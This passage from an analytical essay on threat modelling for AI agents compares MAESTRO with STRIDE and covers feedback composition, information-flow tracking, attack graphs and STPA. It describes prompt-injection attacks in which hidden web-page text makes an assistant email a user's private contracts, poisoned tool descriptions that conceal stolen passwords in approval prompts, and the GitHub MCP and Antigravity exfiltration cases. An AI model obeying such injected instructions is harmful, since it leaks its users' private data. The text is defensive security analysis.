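| Part of the system | Threats | Examples |
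|---|---|---|
| Host and client | 10 | Lookalike tool names; malicious configuration files |
| Language model | 13 | Prompt injection; poisoned training data; model theft |
| Server | 19 | Confused deputy; harmful updates to a trusted server |
| Data stores and tools | 10 | Poisoned tool descriptions; overly broad permissions |
| Authorization server | 5 | Intercepted access tokens |

They classed 22 of the threats as tampering, 16 as information disclosure, 7 as denial of service, 6 as spoofing, 5 as elevation of privilege, and 1 as repudiation.

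The list includes several threats that Ken Huang said were outside STRIDE's scope, such as data poisoning and model theft. It also includes prompt injection, which he left out of his original lists of threats for each layer. At first sight, this suggests that STRIDE can find most of what MAESTRO finds.

However, the researchers took most of the threats from published lists, then assigned each one to a STRIDE category. Ten of the thirteen threats to the language model are OWASP's top ten for language-model applications. Other threats came from Narajala and Habler's *Enterprise-Grade Security for the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, which had applied MAESTRO to the protocol, so MAESTRO may have contributed to the list. The study shows that these threats fit STRIDE's six categories once an analyst knows about them, but not whether an analyst starting with only those categories would have found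 them.

Some threats also fit STRIDE's six categories badly. The researchers classed people's blind trust in a model's answers as tampering, although nobody has altered anything. They classed a model's unpredictable behavior as denial of service. They put lookalike tool names under tampering, but put "tool shadowing", in which a malicious tool poses as a legitimate one, under spoofing. Analysts can evidently disagree about STRIDE's categories as well as MAESTRO's seven layers.

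#### From the list to a test

The researchers ranked the threats with DREAD, another Microsoft method. It adds five ratings of up to 10 points each, for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Poisoned tool descriptions scored 46.5 out of 50, above the threshold of 40 for a critical threat.

The researchers then tried four kinds of poisoned description on seven MCP clients. Six of the clients used the same model, so differences among them came mainly from the software around it. Five of the seven didn't check the descriptions servers sent them. Claude Desktop and the coding assistant Cline asked users to approve each tool call, but users had to scroll sideways to see the full values. An attacker could put stolen passwords in the hidden part and rely on the user approving the call without looking there.

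This is more practical evidence than most MAESTRO analyses offer, and it gives client developers specific faults to fix. The findings are only partly due to STRIDE, because earlier researchers had already described poisoned tool descriptions, and prompt injection, the broader type of attack, was first on OWASP's list.

#### Adapting the six categories

Other researchers have used STRIDE in a similar way. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, reinterprets each STRIDE category for these models before applying it. *MCP-38* (2026) assigns STRIDE categories to 38 MCP threats, and gives some threats more than one. The paper classes a compromised agent that corrupts the information it shares with other agents as tampering, so STRIDE's categories can describe at least some attacks that spread between agents.

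*MCPThreatHive* (2026) uses those assignments to classify new threats automatically. It argues that STRIDE doesn't naturally capture attacks on a model's reasoning but is still a useful way to organize threats. This view fits the evidence from MCP better than the claim that STRIDE is obsolete.

### The missing experiment

No known controlled experiment from 2025 or 2026 isolates MAESTRO's effect on what analysts find in an agent system. The AP2 study's comparison with STRIDE-GPT came closest, but the MAESTRO side had far more time and knowledge of the protocol.

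Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, compared frameworks on a larger scale. They used generative AI to produce about 1,700 possible threats to multi-agent systems, had a specialist review them, and organized the results into 193 main threats. They scored how well each of sixteen security frameworks addressed each threat. OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative scored highest, at 65.3 percent. The frameworks covered unpredictable model behavior least well.

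That study measures what the frameworks contain, not what people find with them. Users can overlook a threat that is in the framework, and experienced analysts can find others on their own. The 65.3 percent figure is also hard to interpret. The researchers write that no framework covers the majority of any single category, so the figure may be an average score rather than the share of threats covered.

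Researchers have run better tests on older methods. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024), a plan for a new experiment, reviews studies in which teams used variants of STRIDE. Those studies measured the teams' productivity, precision (the share of reported threats that are real), and recall (the share of real threats that the team finds).

An evaluation of MAESTRO would need to measure both recall and precision, because a longer list of prompts may produce more false alarms as well as more discoveries. Suppose an agent system has 40 real threats. A team using STRIDE reports 25 threats and is right about 20, for a recall of 50 percent and a precision of 80 percent. A team using MAESTRO reports 60 and is right about 24, which raises recall to 60 percent but lowers precision to 40 percent. The MAESTRO team finds four more real threats but has to investigate 36 false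 alarms, compared with five for the STRIDE team.

A fair experiment would give every team the same system, diagram and amount of time. It would need at least three groups: one with STRIDE alone, one with STRIDE and a list of known threats to agents, and one with the same list arranged in MAESTRO's layers. Without the second group, nobody could tell whether an improvement came from the layers or from the list. If the second group did as well as the third, a company could get the same benefit by adding the list to the STRIDE reviews it already runs.

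## Can layers capture risks that come from combining parts?

A list of known threats, whether or not it is organized by layer, mostly describes what can go wrong with particular parts. But in several of the cases above, the parts worked as intended. For instance, AP2's verifiers correctly accepted valid signatures on a purchase the user didn't want. Whether MAESTRO can help with such failures depends partly on how well an agent can be divided into layers.

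### What layering assumes

Dividing a system into layers works best when each part belongs to one layer, neighboring layers exchange only a few well-defined things, and an engineer can trace a fault to the layer that caused it. Huang drew on similar ideas when he wrote that the layers allow modular development and "clear separation of concerns".

The internet's protocols largely meet these conditions. When someone opens a web page, the browser uses HTTP to request it. TCP divides the data into numbered pieces and resends any that go missing. IP adds the destination's address, and Wi-Fi or a cable carries the result to the next machine. Each layer adds a header, a short block of control information in a fixed format, and does not interpret the rest. A router forwards a packet by its address, so nothing written on the page can change where the packet goes.

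This separation also helps engineers find faults. If a server answers a simple test message but its web pages don't load, the problem is probably above IP. Some problems do cross layers. TCP slows down when packets go missing, because that usually means the network is crowded, so a weak Wi-Fi signal can slow it down even when the network isn't crowded. But such exceptions are few enough for engineers to study one by one.

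### How agents strain these assumptions

Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models can't reliably judge an instruction by its origin, so in an agent the same text can be both data and instruction. A passage from a document store (L2) can therefore redirect the model (L1). The internet equivalent would be a sentence on a web page rerouting the packet that carries it.

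The model's output also determines what happens next. In an ordinary program, a developer fixes the possible steps in advance, and a reviewer can work them out from the code. Leath and Huang point out that an agent's trust boundaries depend on what the model does at runtime. Unless other code limits those actions, a reviewer has to assume that any tool call can follow any other. An agent with twenty tools can make five calls in 3.2 million sequences.

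Memory makes faults harder to locate, because an agent can save a false statement in January and act on it in March. In the invented receipt rule case, the MAESTRO playbook notes that the model might give the correct policy 99 times and the false one once, so a tester who repeats the question may see nothing wrong. The playbook's *Overview* adds that with several agents, it can be very difficult to tell which one contributed the faulty step.

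Even assigning parts to layers is hard. Leath and Huang put an agent's tools in L3 in one passage and in L4 in another. They report that in most of the agent code they have scanned, text passes from the user through the model to the tools with almost no checks. The layers then act as "a single implicit trust domain", in which anyone who controls the model's input can influence everything after it. They attribute this to agent frameworks, which make it easy to connect a model to tools but don't provide checks between layers by default.

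The boundaries on the analyst's map may not exist in the software, which is a problem for a layered method. But developers can create boundaries at individual connections. For example, if the expense agent's payment tool accepts an employee number instead of a bank account number, the model can no longer choose the account.

### Secure parts in an insecure whole

Checking each part separately isn't enough to make a system safe, even when the boundaries between parts are clear. Researchers working on computers for classified information found this in the 1980s, when they tried to build large secure systems from smaller ones. They wanted to ensure that someone who saw only public outputs could learn nothing about secret inputs.

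*Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996) describes two systems that each meet this requirement but fail it when combined. System A counts the secret messages that enter or leave it. At some point it publicly announces that it has stopped, then reports whether the count was odd or even. It can also send any number of secret messages of its own. The report reveals nothing about the incoming messages, because one more outgoing message would have changed the result. System B works the same way, except that it stops when it receives a signal.

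Now suppose an engineer connects the systems so that they send their secret messages to each other, and A's announcement stops B. Let *a* and *b* be the numbers of secret messages that reach A and B from outside, and *s* the number that pass between them.

- A reports whether *a* + *s* is odd or even.
- B reports whether *b* + *s* is odd or even.
- The reports differ exactly when *a* + *b* is odd, whatever the value of *s*.

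Each system hid its inputs behind an unpredictable number. Once connected, the two systems shared the same number, so comparing their reports canceled it out. Anyone who saw the reports differ then knew that at least one secret message came from outside. Inspecting either system alone would have revealed nothing to fix.

#### The problem with feedback

McLean (1994) studied which connections cause this problem in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*. In a cascade, one system sends its output to another. In a feedback connection, each system's output can affect the other. The table shows what happens when two systems that meet the same definition of secrecy are joined in these ways.

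| Definition | Requirement | Holds in a cascade | Holds with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | Any secret activity is compatible with any public activity | Yes | Yes |
| Noninference | Removing all secret activity from a possible history leaves another possible history | Yes | Yes |
| Generalized noninterference | Any secret inputs are compatible with any public activity, though the secret outputs may differ | Yes | Not always |
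| Generalized noninference | The same public activity is possible without the secret inputs, though the secret outputs may differ | Yes | Not always |

McLean concluded that "feedback is the culprit", and showed that it can create a leak where none existed. In one example, two systems process secret work. When a system has no work waiting, there is a 50 percent chance that it publicly reports this. On its own, each system is so fast that work never builds up, so its reports reveal nothing. But when the two form a loop, they keep passing the work back and forth, so one of them always has some. The two reports then never appear together if a malicious program submits secret work, but appear together a quarter of the time if it submits none.

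An accomplice watching the reports can use this difference to receive information. McLean puts the rate at about 0.17 bits per symbol, although the published probabilities give 0.16. Each system on its own had a rate of zero.

An agent's loop is also a form of feedback, since the model sends requests to the tools and the tools return results to the model. McLean's theorems show that a system can be insecure even if every part passed its own review. They can't show whether a particular agent is secure, because nobody has shown that language models meet any of these definitions.

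Engineers can still build secure systems from secure parts if they choose the right property. In *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, McCullough (1990) described restrictiveness, a property that a combined system has if all its parts have it. Roughly, a restrictive system must respond to a public input the same way whether or not a secret input came just before it. System B fails this test because one more secret message before the stop signal changes its report. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved that noninterference is preserved when systems are combined without feedback, and found a way to connect systems with feedback that also preserves it.

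#### Safety as a property of the whole system

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, came to a similar view by studying accidents. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that safety is an emergent property, meaning it depends on how the parts of a system interact. For example, nobody can tell whether a chemical plant is safe by examining a single valve.

One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which was lost in 1999. Its software most likely mistook the jolt of the landing legs unfolding for contact with the ground and turned off the engines too early. The legs and the software each met their requirements, so more reliable parts would not have helped. The designers had not accounted for how one would affect the other.

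### Three acceptable tools

Willison described a similar problem in agents. An attacker can steal data from an agent that can read private information, receive text from untrusted sources, and send data to the outside world. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

Suppose a consultant's AI assistant has three tools. One reads files on her computer, another retrieves saved copies of web pages from a search company, and the third sends email. She asks the assistant to compare a client's contract with some new regulations and email the client a summary. One of the pages it reads contains a hidden instruction to send all her other contracts to a different address. The assistant opens those contracts and emails them. Every tool worked correctly, and the task needed all three.

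Removing any one of the tools would have prevented the theft:

- Without email, the assistant might follow the instruction and open the contracts, but it couldn't send them.
- Without web access, it could send the contracts, but the attacker's page couldn't tell it to.
- Without access to files, the attacker could make it send unwanted email but couldn't get the contracts.

An analyst could therefore approve each tool, and even each pair of tools, without noticing the danger.

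Tools often combine these abilities. A browser reads untrusted text and can also send data out, because an agent can include stolen information in the web address it requests. Willison's example is GitHub's MCP server, which had all three abilities. It could read public issues written by anyone, open private repositories, and publish their contents in a proposed code change.

By June 2025 Willison had listed seventeen similar attacks, including several involving ChatGPT and Microsoft's assistants. The suppliers fixed most of the flaws quickly, usually by blocking the route by which data left. Willison's *21 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* includes a later attack on Antigravity, Google's programming tool. Researchers at PromptArmor used instructions hidden in tiny type on a web page to make the agent collect passwords and code from the user's workspace and send them out through its browser.

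#### Why a search between layers may miss it

All three of the consultant's tools can belong to the same layer. The MAESTRO playbook's *MAESTRO Layers* puts MCP servers and tool definitions in L3, while Huang's original list puts tool misuse in L7. Either way, an analyst who looks only for attacks between layers has no reason to compare the tools with each other.

A careful analyst could still find the theft by following the data. The malicious page comes from outside (L7), the files are in L2, and the stolen contracts go out to L7. The cross-layer search found the attack on the expense agent in the same way.

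The theft is easier to miss when someone adds a tool later. Before the assistant had email, its framework already exchanged data with the consultant's files and the search company, so the layer map already showed links in both directions between L3 and L7. Email adds another connection between the same two layers, so the map doesn't change even though the theft is now possible.

Such changes happen often. Leath and Huang say the main problem they found when teams used their scanner was that threat models became outdated, because developers keep adding tools and rewriting prompts. MCP also lets users combine tools from different suppliers, who can't know what else the user has installed.

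#### Searching twenty tools

Twenty tools form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. An analyst who spent five minutes on each group of three would need 95 hours to check them all, and one more tool would add another 190 groups.

As a shortcut, the analyst can ask whether each tool has each of Willison's three abilities, which takes only 60 answers, then check whether any agent has all three. But this works only for combinations already known to be dangerous. An agent with access to files and the web might delete the files after reading a malicious page. An analyst looking for the trifecta would miss this risk because no data leaves the system.

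### How well MAESTRO addresses these risks

Huang and his co-authors recognize that dangerous behavior can come from interactions between parts. MAESTRO addresses this in three ways, though none fully solves the problem.

Leath and Huang describe the agent ecosystem (L7) as the layer where risk comes from combining agents, tools, memory and outside services. They note that a tool call may look harmless alone but become part of an attack when a model combines it with others. Analysts can record such risks under L7, but none of the thirteen threats on Huang's original list for that layer concerns a dangerous combination of otherwise acceptable tools.

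Leath and Huang's own results also show the limits of relying on L7. Their scanner, TITO, found its most important attack path by tracing data through the code, not by examining L7.

Huang's method requires analysts to search for threats that cross layers after they list each layer's own threats. In August 2026, he wrote that the threats in the July incidents "live in the seams" between layers. But his instructions don't require a search for dangerous combinations of parts within a single layer. The playbook's general questions for the cross-layer step cover failures that spread between layers, agents with more access than their users, chains of trust and growing bias. None of them covers tools that become dangerous when used together.

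For this problem, the playbook's preparation is probably more helpful than the seven layers, because one of its ten phases is to trace each valuable item through the system. Tracing a contract would lead from the file tool to the model and then to the email tool, even though both tools are in L3.

The controls in MAESTRO v2's cross-cutting layers could prevent the theft if they tracked the agent's earlier actions. For example, a control could block email to new addresses after the agent had read an outside page. The Cloud Security Alliance summary of v2 doesn't specify whether its controls work this way. A control that checked each call separately would probably allow all three, because the consultant had given the assistant permission to use every tool.

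### Methods that start from connections

Other methods start with how parts affect each other. Information-flow tracking, attack graphs and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) are especially relevant to agents.

#### Information-flow tracking

Information-flow tracking attaches labels to data and keeps them as the data moves. In the consultant's assistant, her contracts would be labeled "private" and web pages "untrusted". After reading both, the model could produce text influenced by either, so its output would get both labels. A rule at the email tool could then block a message containing that output or ask her to approve it.

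The idea comes from the same research on classified computers. Brackin and colleagues describe the Bell-LaPadula model, in which an untrusted program can read information only at or below its own security level and write only at or above it, so a program cleared for secret files can't write to a public file. If these rules cover every route between programs, they prevent leaks even when a program is malicious, so they could also contain a model that follows an attacker's instructions.

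But useful agents need exceptions. The consultant wants her assistant to read a private contract and email a summary to someone outside her company. In the Bell-LaPadula model, a program that has to cross levels becomes a "trusted process", exempt from the usual rules, and the model has no standard way to check that it behaves safely. An exception for the consultant's assistant would allow the same connection the attacker wants to use.

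TITO applies a simpler form of flow tracking to source code by treating the model's output as untrusted. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) proposes CaMeL, which tracks data while the agent runs. One model writes a program based only on the user's request. A separate model without tools reads untrusted text, and ordinary code checks where each value came from before allowing a tool call. A malicious page could therefore put false information in the consultant's summary, but it couldn't add a step that sends out her other contracts.

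Flow tracking needs accurate labels and must cover every route the data can take, including memory. If labels spread too widely, the system treats almost everything as private and untrusted, and users have to approve so many actions that they may stop reading the warnings. Flow tracking can also miss harm that breaks no flow rule, such as an agent sending a permitted summary that contains a serious mistake.

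#### Attack graphs

An attack graph maps the conditions an attacker needs and the steps that create them. The analyst can start with the attacker's goal and work backward. For the consultant's contracts to reach the attacker, three things must all be true:

1. The attacker's text can reach the model.
2. The model can get the contracts.
3. The model can send them to an address the attacker controls.

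A program can search for every way to meet these conditions. It follows only the paths that lead to the goal, so it doesn't have to examine all 1,140 groups of tools. The search also shows where a control would have the most effect. Blocking unknown email addresses would close this path, but if the assistant could also post on a public website, the graph would show a second path.

*ATAG* (2025) adapts this approach to agents by extending MulVAL, an established program that builds attack graphs from logical rules. The analyst needs to describe the system's parts, connections and weaknesses in a form the program can use. The graph can combine known steps in unexpected ways, but it can't include a kind of step that nobody has written a rule for. An attack graph would also miss the invented receipt rule unless the analyst treated the model's mistake as a possible starting point.

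Attack graphs often represent a step as either working or not. But a model might follow a hidden instruction once in fifty attempts, so the analyst also needs to estimate that rate and how many times an attacker can try.

#### System-theoretic process analysis

Leveson developed STPA to find hazards that come from interactions, including those between people and machines. Analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent. Next, they draw the system as a set of control loops, showing who or what can give commands and what information comes back. They then ask when each command could be dangerous:

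- when nobody gives it
- when someone gives it in the wrong circumstances
- when it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order
- when it stops too soon or continues too long

Finally, the analyst works out what could cause each dangerous command, without having to assume there is an attacker. For the consultant's assistant, sending email is dangerous when the message contains information she didn't intend to share. The assistant might do this because a web page has changed its understanding of the task, or because it has confused two clients with similar names. Checking the recipient and attachments against her original request helps in both cases.

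STPA also works well for failures that involve staff. At OpenAI in June 2026, a security alert reached the people responsible, but they let the test continue. An analyst using STPA would ask what happens if nobody gives the command to stop, and whether the staff have enough information to decide. A map of software connections might show the alert arriving but not the failure to stop the test.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi et al., 2026) proposes using STPA to identify hazards in an agent's work. The resulting safety requirements would then become rules about data flows and sequences of tool calls, which software could enforce. This combines STPA's broad view with flow tracking's automatic checks.

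STPA depends on analysts who understand the whole system, including how staff use it, and its results vary with their knowledge. It can also take a lot of time. It is unlikely to reveal a flaw in a particular version of a software library, which a conventional scanner could find quickly.

### Combining connections with layers

A company doesn't have to choose between these methods and MAESTRO. An analyst can use the seven layers to make a complete list of parts, then record what each one can do. Part of the list for the consultant's assistant might look like this:

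| Part | Layer | Can provide private data | Can bring in untrusted text | Can send data out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File tool | L3 | Yes | No | No |
| Web tool | L3 | No | Yes | No |
| Email tool | L3 | No | No | Yes |
| Memory | L2 | Yes | Yes, if the assistant saves notes from web pages | No |
| Logs | L5 | Yes | Yes | Yes, if an outside company stores them |

The layers are useful here because someone who considered only the tools might forget the logs. An attacker who broke into the monitoring company could get the contracts from the logs, even if the email tool were secure.

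The analyst then draws every connection, including those within a layer, and combines the answers for all the parts that can influence each other. Checking each agent separately can miss risks. Suppose the consultant gives web access to one agent and the file and email tools to another. If they share a memory, the first can save a malicious instruction that the second later follows. OpenAI's agents left each other messages through a package service in much the same way.

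A simple program can repeat this check whenever someone adds a tool or connection. For the most serious losses, the analyst can use an attack graph to look for longer paths and STPA to examine important commands, such as sending a message or making a payment. The layer labels can still help managers decide who should fix a problem, as long as one person is responsible for the whole path.

The AP2 camera purchase shows why the analyst should examine commands as well as connections. The shopping agent has to read the merchant's terms and send a payment request, so a table like the one above would mark normal and overpriced purchases the same way. An STPA analyst would ask when signing a payment could be dangerous, such as when the amount exceeds the user's limit.
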